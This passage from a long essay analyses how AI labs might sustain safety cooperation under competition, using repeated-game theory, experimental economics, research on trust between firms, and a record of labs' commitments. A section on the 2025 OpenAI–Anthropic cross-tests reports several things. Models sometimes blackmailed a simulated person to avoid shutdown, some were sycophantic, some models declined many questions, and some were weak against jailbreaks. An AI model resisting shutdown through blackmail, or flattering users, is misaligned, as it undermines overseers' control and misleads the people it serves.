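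The threshold of 0.5 applies only if a lab learns of a breach before the next round. Suppose the labs have promised to keep their training runs below a certain size, and one of them secretly starts a larger run. If a round lasts three months, its rival may learn of the run only when the model comes out a year later. The cheater then gets 5 in each of four rounds before dropping to 1. Keeping the promise is now the better choice only if *d*⁴ is at least 0.5, which requires a *d* of at least about 0.84. A lab with a *d* of 0.7 would therefore break the promise if its rival could check only at release, but would keep it if the rival could check every quarter.

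A rival may never learn of a skipped test if the lab does not publish its results. Suppose the rival discovers each skipped test with probability *q*, and *d* is 0.9. Skipping one test gains the lab 2. If the rival finds out, the lab loses 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2 × 0.9/0.1, or 18, today. Keeping the commitment is worthwhile if 18*q* is at least 2, so *q* must be at least 1/9. This requirement is modest, but it rises quickly as *d* falls. At a *d* of 0.6, the same loss is worth only 3, and the rival would have to discover at least two in every three skipped tests.

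*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the risk of disaster to this kind of secrecy. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid getting ahead by pacing, which means deliberately slowing development to exactly the speed of safety research. Each firm paces as long as it has seen the other do so, and races forever after a breach.

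A firm's threat to match a rival's racing works only if both firms would earn more by pacing together than by racing together. When the risk of disaster is low enough, they would earn more by racing, so the threat deters neither. When the risk is very high, a firm whose rival always paces is better off pacing too, so no threat is needed. Between these extremes, pacing survives only if firms can't hide new capabilities for too long before deploying them, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out.

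In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the longest workable delay depends heavily on the perceived danger. With the profit and discount values from one of their examples, and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, cutting that risk by a third shortens the longest workable delay to about a seventh of its original length. Two labs that disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about how much secrecy their agreement can withstand. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the actual delay with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab.

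### When one lab may soon win

If two labs knew which round would be their last, nothing would deter either from cheating in it. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first round. Real labs do not know which round will be their last, but a growing chance that one of them will soon win decisively has a similar effect, because it lowers *d*.

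Suppose patience alone would give a *d* of 0.95. If breaches are visible at once, the grim trigger works until the chance of the rivalry ending in any given round passes about 47 per cent. If a breach stays hidden for four rounds, a 12 per cent chance is enough to make it fail. Cheating may also win the race, in which case *T* rises as *d* falls. Reciprocity is therefore weakest when the labs are close to building the systems they most fear.

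A common proposal is to divide a large promise into smaller ones. Suppose a lab values a benefit next year at only 0.4 times the same benefit today, which is too low to sustain a promise that its rival checks once a year. At the same discount rate, the lab values a benefit next quarter at about 0.8 times the same benefit today, so it might keep four quarterly promises where it would break an annual one. Each smaller promise also puts less at risk. However, this approach assumes that rivals can see whether each promise was kept when it ends, and that no lab can win by breaking just one. If a lab expects its next training run to put it beyond its rivals' reach, the threat of losing their future cooperation won't deter it.

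Experiments support both the problem and, more weakly, the reply. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó) compared games that could end at random after any round with games of a fixed length, and people cooperated more when they did not know which round would be the last. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016), a survey published in 2018, reports that cooperation in fixed-length games always drops close to zero in the last round. It also describes two experiments where players could change their choices continuously, the limiting case of small steps. Players cooperated in both, and in one a known end could lead to more cooperation than a random one. However, these players had no way to win outright.

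### Tit for tat and honest mistakes

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against each other by computer. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won the first tournament of 14 entries and a second of 62. In the second tournament, the chance of another round was always 99.654 per cent, which implies an expected length of almost 290 rounds, more than any lab can count on having with its rivals.

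Tit for tat seems to suit labs better than the grim trigger because it punishes each breach only once. But it copes badly with mistakes. Suppose two labs both play it, and one lab's test report is lost, so its rival believes it skipped the test. The rival skips its next test in response, the first lab then retaliates, and they keep taking turns skipping. If a lab that tests alone earns 0, each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Another mistake may return both labs to testing or leave them both skipping every round. Over a long enough period, all four combinations of testing and skipping become equally common, however rare the mistakes, and the average falls to 2.25.

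Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three strategies for handling mistakes. Generous tit for tat lets some defections go unpunished, and it did very well against players that had not adapted to mistakes. Contrite tit for tat does not hit back when it is punished for its own mistake. It did even better among players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without being open to exploitation. Pavlov changes its choice whenever its last payoff was low. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund had reported in *Nature* in 1993 that Pavlov succeeded in evolutionary simulations, but Wu and Axelrod found that it was not robust. It would also be an odd policy for a lab with safety commitments, because a lab that followed it and profited from cheating would keep cheating until its victim responded.

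A lab that forgives too many breaches gives its rivals a reason to cheat. A lab that skips one test against a generous rival gains 2. If the rival retaliates in the next round, the lab loses 3, after which both can return to testing. Even a perfectly patient lab therefore gains by cheating once if its rival forgives more than a third of breaches. When *d* is 0.9, the limit is about a quarter. Frozen Evolution, a reference work on evolutionary biology, gives a similar figure of 30 per cent for the generous strategy that Nowak and Sigmund studied. In their simulations, according to Discover magazine, generous players prospered only after stricter ones had cleared the way for them. Labs do not evolve like simulated populations, but the same order makes sense for them, because a lab can more safely overlook a late report once its rivals have learned that it will not overlook every breach.

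### Punishing when nobody cheated

A lab often cannot tell whether a rival broke a commitment, made a mistake or had good luck. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same difficulty in cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that someone cheated, or only that demand was weak. If the firms ignored low prices, any of them could cheat safely, so they respond to every sufficiently low price by producing at full capacity for a while, then return to the agreement. This threat deters all of them from cheating, so when a low price does occur, each firm can infer that nobody cheated. They must carry out the threat anyway, because otherwise it would no longer deter cheating.

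Labs could be in the same position. If a rival's new model is much better than expected, the rival may have done a secret training run or just had a good idea. Suppose honest progress looks like a breach in 5 per cent of rounds. Two labs that both play the grim trigger would have only a 36 per cent chance of still cooperating after 20 rounds. A temporary punishment does less damage, but it has to last long enough to deter breaches. The table shows the shortest punishment that makes keeping the commitment better for a lab than breaking it in the worked example. It assumes that *d* is 0.9, that both labs skip tests until the punishment ends, and that there are no false alarms.

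| Chance that the rival discovers a breach | Shortest punishment that deters it |
|---|---|
| Certain | 2 rounds |
| 1 in 2 | 3 rounds |
| 1 in 3 | 4 rounds |
| 1 in 5 | 8 rounds |
| 1 in 9 | Forever |

A lab can be more forgiving when it has better information about its rival. A lab that rarely catches breaches has to rely on harsh punishments, which do the most damage when the lab punishes a rival that has kept the commitment.

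### What people do in repeated games

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round the game continued with a fixed probability, which took the place of *d*. When a game ended, players started another with a new partner.

The survey uses two thresholds for *d*. The lower one is the grim-trigger condition derived above, which assumes that the other player is sure to reciprocate. Above the higher one, a player does better by cooperating even if the other player is equally likely to play the grim trigger or to defect in every round, so this threshold also depends on what a player loses by cooperating alone. The higher threshold is 0.6 in the worked example. It is 0.75 in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that tests alone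 loses more relative to the benefit of cooperation. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a game. The games in the last row are also in the row above.

| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* is below the lower threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| *d* meets the lower threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| *d* meets the higher threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

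People learned to defect when cooperation could not benefit them, but many also defected when it could. In the seventh game of experiments that met the lower threshold, cooperation ranged from zero to 87 per cent. It was high only when conditions were much better than the theory requires. Two labs that only just meet the threshold should therefore not expect to cooperate.

Most players followed simple strategies, mainly tit for tat, the grim trigger or constant defection, and they seem to have been seeking long-run profit. In one experiment that the survey describes, people who gave more money to a stranger in a separate game were more cooperative only when repetition could not sustain cooperation. This suggests that goodwill may matter most when reciprocity fails.

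Players cooperated less only when their information was very poor. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, reviewed by Dal Bó and Fréchette, each player received a private and sometimes false report of what the other had done. In the first round, 78 per cent of players cooperated when reports were right 90 per cent of the time. That fell to 44 per cent when reports were right 60 per cent of the time, about the level expected in a game played once. In another experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber usually reversed one choice in eight at random. Strategies that overlook a first failure to cooperate, or later forgive it, then fitted 74 per cent of behaviour, compared with 47 per cent when there were no errors.

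With more than two players, it also matters whether people know who cheated. Camera and Casari put players in groups of four and changed the pairs from round to round. When players could see what each person had done, 89 per cent cooperated in the second round with a new partner who had cooperated with someone else, and 62 per cent with one who had defected against someone else. If the partner had defected against them, 40 per cent cooperated. Telling players how many people had defected, without saying who, was much less effective. For labs, a general report that the industry is cutting corners would probably do less than a report that names the lab doing it.

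Reciprocity can also spread bad conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the race-game study from the previous section, the 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. This finding came from a later, exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. The unsafe player also bore the risk alone, whereas a lab's accident could harm everyone.

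### From students to companies

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Bigoni and colleagues ran an experiment like Camera and Casari's with university staff, who cooperated less than students but still more than one would expect in a game played once. The survey found no reliable link between cooperation and gender, economic training or attitude to risk. These findings make it less likely that the results depend on one kind of person, but they do not show how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

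Experience is a more serious difference. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how cooperation in one version of the game would change if the chance of another round rose from about 10 to about 90 per cent. In people's first game, cooperation would rise only from 49 to 62 per cent, but in their fifteenth it would rise from 20 to 81 per cent. AI labs will not get to run the race to advanced AI fifteen times, so they may respond to the prospect of future rounds as weakly as beginners do.

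Players in the experiments also know the payoffs and the chance of another round, while AI labs disagree about both. But AI labs can hire people to work out their long-term interests, negotiate for months and write down what counts as a breach. So the experiments are better evidence about which conditions help cooperation than about how often AI labs would cooperate.

### What labs would have to do

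A lab can reciprocate only what it can see, such as a named evaluator publishing a test report by a certain date. A promise to "take safety seriously" gives rivals no specific action to reciprocate. OpenAI's pledge in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators at least concerns an action that outsiders can look for.

The response should also be proportionate. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in experiments where players could pay to punish each other, cooperation rose but average earnings did not, and the players who did best cooperated without punishing. A threat to end cooperation forever is also hard to believe, because after a breakdown both labs would gain by starting again. They would do better to agree in advance what a lab must do to be readmitted after a breach, such as publishing what happened and repeating the test under supervision. This would let an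 honest lab make amends and would penalize a dishonest one.

A suitable penalty is the hardest thing to find. In the worked example, a lab punishes its rival by skipping its own tests, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it does so by racing. Both penalties endanger the public and the lab that imposes them. A lab that cares about safety may be unwilling to carry out such a threat, and its rivals know this, so the threat becomes less credible the more careful the lab is.

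Labs therefore need to be able to withhold something a rival values that has no bearing on safety, such as a patent licence or a share in a joint commercial project. They could also each leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it for a proven breach. If a lab expects a third of breaches to be discovered, the deposit must be a little over three times what the lab would gain from a breach. A deposit would still deter a lab that expected the rivalry to end soon, as long as the third party could collect it afterwards. But no lab is likely to put up a deposit as large as what it would gain by winning outright.

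## Does goodwill between companies matter when their leaders are not friends?

Companies that do business with each other rarely demand deposits or plan retaliation in advance. They rely on habit, reputation and acquaintance, and sociologists have studied how much these matter. Most of this research concerns buyers and suppliers, who gain from each other's success, whereas AI labs often gain at each other's expense. It is still useful evidence about whether companies can rely on each other when their leaders are not friends.

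### Business without contracts

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms to learn when companies plan a deal carefully and use the law to enforce it. Most described the goods and the price with care but often settled little else. One packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that, in each year, between 60 and 75 per cent of them had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

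Companies were just as informal when something went wrong. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected that they could cancel an order by paying the seller's major expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. Only five of 12 purchasing agents had been in a contract dispute where both sides had lawyers, and none had been through a trial.

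Macaulay's explanation rests mostly on assurance, with some goodwill and little affection. Both sides usually knew what the seller owed, because the goods were standard or the buyer could test them on delivery. Buyers split their orders among several suppliers so that one failure would not stop production. Sellers wanted repeat business, and purchasing agents gossiped about those who let them down. Salesmen who had to face angry customers pressed their own factories to deliver. Personal ties also helped. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and their bosses might belong to the same country club.

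Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, 17 made machinery, and none made food, textiles or petroleum products. A bigger problem with applying his findings to AI is that labs lack several of the conditions he describes. A buyer can measure a steel part when it arrives, but nobody can tell as quickly whether a rival's model was safe to release. A manufacturer can also recover from one bad delivery more easily than the public could from a disastrous release.

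The companies Macaulay studied did write detailed contracts when the stakes were high or the deal was unusual. The sale of the Empire State Building for $65 million took more than 100 lawyers and 400 pages. Two makers of special machines negotiated carefully because each machine tied up so much of their capital. A promise to hold back a frontier model is more like these cases than like a routine order. One lawyer told Macaulay he was sick of hearing clients say "We can trust old Max" when the problem was reaching an agreement that both sides understood. Lab leaders who promise each other to go "slow" could have the same problem.

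Detailed contracts also have drawbacks. Some businessmen told Macaulay that asking for one shows distrust, and that a partner held to one does only what it literally requires. Later research on whether formal rules reduce trust is mixed. *Interorganizational Trust*, a review by Zaheer and Harris (2006), lists a 1984 study by Van de Ven and Walker that found no support for the claim that monitoring and formal rules destroy trust, and a 1993 survey by Moorman, Deshpandé and Zaltman that linked formal organisation to lower trust. Rival labs can probably accept this risk, since they have less trust to lose than old trading partners do.

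### Trust between people and trust between companies

Macaulay's interviews did not separate a purchasing agent's trust in a salesman from one company's trust in another. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998), in *Does trust matter?*, used surveys to examine the two separately in 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment. Interpersonal trust is the trust that an employee who handles the relationship places in their counterpart. Interorganisational trust is the trust that a company's members collectively place in the other company. Zaheer and colleagues defined trust in terms of reliability, predictability and fairness, and estimated how each kind affected negotiation costs, conflict and the success of the exchange.

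The two kinds of trust were related but distinct, so a company can trust a supplier even when its staff dislike the supplier's salesman. The two kinds also played different roles in negotiation and performance. The study found some support for the predicted link between trust and performance, although the link did not take exactly the form Zaheer and colleagues had expected.

For AI labs, this means that a quarrel between two chief executives is weak evidence about what their safety teams expect of each other. The quarrel still matters, because a chief executive has far more power over a lab than a purchasing agent has over a factory. Either chief executive can end the safety teams' cooperation within a day, even if it has lasted for years.

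Other studies in Zaheer and Harris's review suggest how much personal ties matter. Seabright and colleagues found in 1992 that a relationship between two organisations was less likely to end when the people who handled it were attached to each other, but more likely to end once the organisations no longer suited each other's needs. In the 1993 survey, people trusted partners more if they saw them as expert, sincere and discreet, and less if they saw them as congenial. This is only one survey, but it should reassure labs whose staff do not enjoy each other's company.

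*Does Familiarity Breed Trust?* (Gulati and Sytch, 2008) used data on the suppliers of two large American carmakers and found that trust did not grow steadily with time, because relationships went through an early period of ambivalence. Companies that resembled each other gained more trust from the same length of history. Frontier labs are similar organisations, which should help them, but many of their relationships are only a few years old. The paper also cites a study by Mayer and Argyres, which found that companies could not foresee the hazards of a contract and added protections only after something had gone wrong. Learning this way is tolerable with car parts but may not be with frontier AI.

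### When close ties stop helping

In *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996), the sociologist Brian Uzzi studied the New York clothing industry, where a company could easily replace its partners and so should have had little use for close relationships. The study drew on 117 hours of interviews with 43 people at 23 firms. The interviewees distinguished one-off deals from close relationships, in which partners shared sensitive information, solved problems together and did favours without setting a repayment. For example, if a fabric caused trouble, a close partner might make a short jacket from it instead of a long one, while a stranger would refuse to pay.

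Uzzi then tested whether close ties helped contractors, the firms that sew clothes for manufacturers, to survive. He studied 479 of them in 1991, when about a quarter failed. He measured closeness by how much a contractor concentrated its business, squaring the share of its work that it did for each manufacturer and adding the results. A contractor that split its work 40, 50 and 10 per cent among three manufacturers scored 0.42 (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01), and one with a single customer scored 1. The predicted failure rate was 27 per cent for contractors with the lowest scores and 14 per cent for those with the highest.

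The harm from close ties appeared in the manufacturers' own networks. Contractors were safest if their manufacturers used a mixture of close and arm's-length ties, and more likely to fail if the manufacturers relied almost entirely on one or the other. Uzzi's equation puts the lowest risk at about 0.26 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. The statistical evidence for this turning point is weaker than the evidence that a contractor's own close ties help. Uzzi (1997) explains in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* that, beyond a threshold, close ties can expose firms to outside shocks or cut them off from information outside their network.

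The share of business a contractor does with one customer is an imperfect measure of closeness, because the contractor may be dependent on that customer rather than close to it. The danger of insulation still seems relevant to AI, because the safety teams at the leading labs could all miss the same problem if they learned their methods from each other. Outside evaluators who use different methods would reduce that risk, as long as the labs do not treat them as part of the same group.

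Uzzi also found that belonging to a business group roughly halved a contractor's odds of failure. These groups were often built around chief executives who were relatives or former colleagues. The leaders of several frontier labs are former colleagues too, but this has not made them allies.

### Former colleagues in charge of rival labs

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, co-chaired it with Elon Musk when it began as a non-profit in December 2015. Musk left the board in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he left at the end of 2020, then founded Anthropic with several former colleagues.

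In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming that they had abandoned the non-profit's founding purpose. They denied it, and OpenAI countersued in 2025. Altman and Amodei are also public rivals, though mostly outside court. When Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads in February 2026 that mocked the arrival of advertising in AI chatbots, Altman called the ads dishonest.

A shared past and a shared fear of AI have therefore not made the leaders friends. The lawsuit matters more for safety commitments than the argument about advertising, because it concerns whether OpenAI kept a promise about its purpose. A rival that believes Musk's claim has reason to doubt OpenAI's later promises, while one that thinks he sued to hurt a competitor has reason to distrust him. Neither dispute is much evidence of how carefully these companies' engineers test their models.

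The same men publicly agreed with each other on 12 September 2026. Amodei published an essay that morning calling for slower development of the most capable models, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed 90 minutes after that. That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

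Personal hostility evidently does not stop lab leaders from endorsing the same policy. But posting a few words online takes little effort, and goodwill is not the only possible explanation. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their stance was an election-season ploy or a bid for regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are meant to control.

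Sacks is right to look for actions that require sacrifice, but honest labs could fail his test. In a stag hunt, a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still refuse to go first if it doubts its rivals. A more revealing test would be what each lab does once it has good evidence that the others have slowed down. A lab that speeds up even then was either insincere or in a prisoner's dilemma.

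### Researchers who know each other

People below the top move between labs and take their opinions with them. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling future, highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and then joined Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic that August.

People who move between labs know whom they can trust at their old lab and whom to call there in an emergency. But they may think poorly of their old lab, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell their new colleagues. A line of communication that depends on two former colleagues ends when one of them changes jobs again, unless their employers have made it official.

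Researchers have also tried to establish common norms. One of the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, calls for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among those who research and develop AI. Conn (2017) asked researchers and ethicists about it for *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*. All agreed with it, but several doubted that anyone could put it into practice. Susan Craw, a professor at Robert Gordon University, thought it might work better in universities than in companies, which have a competitive advantage to protect. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University thought that AI researchers were too fragmented to share a culture at all.

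Others told Conn why the principle might still be useful. Joshua Greene of Harvard wanted people to commit to it before anyone had a strong incentive not to. Shahar Avin, who studied extreme risks at a research centre in Cambridge, praised industry labs for publishing their work openly. He thought skilled researchers were in such demand that they could hold their employers to good norms. Labs have since put competition ahead of open publication in important cases. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing competition and safety. On this point, Craw's doubts have proved more accurate than Avin's optimism.

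Avin's argument about bargaining power is still plausible. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", two months before their leaders endorsed a slower pace. The timing does not show that the letter changed the leaders' minds, since Berkowitz describes strong pressure from the public and legislators by then. Signing with 1,100 others is also less risky for an employee than protesting alone. But employees do not speak for a company's sales department, so the letter is better evidence of concern inside the labs than a press release.

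The signatories cannot bind their employers, but they can refuse work, complain to the board or leave, much as Macaulay's salesmen could make trouble for a factory that delivered late. Rivals could reasonably find this somewhat reassuring even if they like no one at the lab, because a lab with many worried employees would find it harder to break a safety commitment quietly.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

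In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab gave the other access through its developer API and relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. Neither lab handed over the models themselves or its training methods.

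OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting request. They were less resistant than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. The OpenAI models answered more often but also made more things up.

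Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. Most models from both labs were sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. In artificial scenarios, all the models sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated person to avoid being shut down.

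Anthropic warned that these were not exact comparisons. Each lab knew its own models better than its rival's, and the scenarios were artificial. The tests also did not cover finished products such as ChatGPT, which have further safeguards. The exercise is more seriously limited as evidence about trust because the models were already on sale, so no result could delay a launch. Neither lab had much to lose if the other behaved badly, which Askell and colleagues call low exposure.

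Each lab published findings unflattering to itself, which would be unlikely if it only wanted to embarrass a competitor. Each also gained free testing by experts and a reputation for openness, so self-interest could explain most of the cooperation. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that the team had broken a rule against using Claude to build competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the two matters were unrelated and that he expected fierce competition to continue. As Baier's account allows, the labs trusted each other with one task but not another.

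Both labs called the exercise a pilot, and it does not show that they would repeat it with an unreleased model, when a bad result might cost weeks of sales. Regular tests of unreleased models, on dates fixed in advance, would be much better evidence. It is also unclear whether the exercise changed either lab's conduct. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released that August, was less sycophantic and more resistant to misuse. But OpenAI was already preparing GPT-5 during the tests, so Anthropic's findings may have had little to do with the improvement.

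### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and identify good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum also created a safety research fund with an initial $10 million, which is tiny compared with its members' budgets.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and model capabilities that could cause serious harm. Members still keep their training methods and product plans to themselves, and antitrust law limits what competitors may discuss. They also have a reason not to warn each other when a model acquires a dangerous ability, because rivals would learn that the ability is within reach, and some dangerous abilities are commercially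 useful.

The Forum's members have the most reason to share information when they all face the same threat. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. Each would lose money if the copying succeeded, so they did not need goodwill to cooperate. Still, the exchange suggests that companies can use a common channel even when their leaders are on bad terms. If they keep using it for commercial threats, it will be available when one needs to warn the others about a safety problem.

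Evidence that the Forum has made anyone safer is harder to find. Its publications describe good practice, but they do not show that a member changed a test or delayed a release because of something another member told it. The public sees little of what members tell each other, so even a successful warning might never become public.

Investment also connects some of these companies. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a long-standing partnership with OpenAI. An investor in a rival profits when that rival does well, which lowers enmity, as *Racing to the Precipice* uses the term, even without affection. The effect may be too small to matter. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6 and 5, a company that cared only about money would still skip the test unless it owned more than a third of its rival.

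### Telling goodwill from self-interest

Self-interest is enough to explain most of the cooperation among AI labs so far, because the labs have given up little and everyone involved has benefited. Goodwill may have played a larger part in the mutual tests, at least among the researchers who arranged them. Companies could come to follow the Forum's agreement as a matter of routine, whoever is in charge, because it is the accepted procedure.

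How a lab treats a rival that cannot return the favour would be good evidence of whether it has goodwill. Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a flaw in another company's model that endangers only that company's customers. They could announce it and perhaps win some of those customers, or tell the company privately and give it time to fix the problem. If they choose the private route even for a small company with nothing to offer in return, they are probably not hoping for future favours. They may still be following a professional habit, since computer security researchers often report flaws privately first. Goodwill would be more likely if they went beyond that custom, for example by spending weeks helping to fix the flaw.

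A routine should survive a change of people. If two labs keep exchanging test results after the researchers who began the practice have left, and while their chief executives are insulting each other in public, the exchange probably doesn't depend on personal ties. An exchange that lapses when one researcher resigns probably did depend on them. If labs cooperate out of self-interest, they will probably share less as a launch approaches, or as soon as one of them takes a clear lead.

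Outsiders cannot currently make most of these observations. The Forum could help by publishing how many warnings its members exchange each year and how many lead a member to change a safeguard or delay a release, without revealing what the warnings contain.

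## Have AI companies kept their safety promises under competition?

Rivals and regulators see little of what happens inside a frontier lab, but they can compare its public promises with what it later publishes and does. The first large set of promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

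### The 2023 promises to the White House

The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks, report publicly on their models, and protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The companies faced no penalties for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking that they kept them.

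In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. They gave a company a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their colleagues. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

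The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The table shows how much the results varied between promises.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
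| Join a body for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 of 16 |
| Give safety teams real authority or resources | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

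Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Every company reported what its models could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Such reports also help to sell the model.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, but this does not show that the Forum made them more careful, because companies that already did most of what the commitments asked may have been the most willing to join. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar about the first seven signatories, which averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent.

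The average score of 92 per cent for labelling AI-made audio and images means little, because half the companies did not make such models and so met most of these indicators automatically. A low score may reflect secrecy, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A lab might protect its model weights well but publish nothing about it for fear of helping thieves. However, at least one company had published evidence for each of the indicators on weights, so the others could probably have published more. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what any company did.

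The original promise also covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a dangerous model without breaking the promise. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In the same month as the first commitments, OpenAI made a more demanding promise of its own, to give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the safety team that Jan Leike co-led. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received it. Computing power given to safety research cannot also train the next product, and outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided it.

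### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises to governments, and four more joined later. They included Chinese, Korean and European companies as well as the American labs. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and how it will respond to them. Each company also had to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

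Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft ready and promised to revise it within three months, but the final version took six months. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 companies that had promised a framework as having published one.

Some of these documents promise very little. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could therefore meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a document that barely restricted it.

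Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute about whether it had kept its safety commitments. The company opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Critics said the card lacked detail, and Google later published a fuller report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks. It had earlier described the March release as experimental.

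The Seoul text can be read either way because it calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, and it allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information. Google's defence is weaker under the 2023 commitments, which called for a report on every significant new public release. Regardless of what Google called the release, members of the public were using the model for three weeks without a report.

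Other labs besides Google also put launches first. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. Anthropic published a long report on the day it released Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, but eight days earlier it had removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard that the model would have to meet.

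### Promises that depend on rivals

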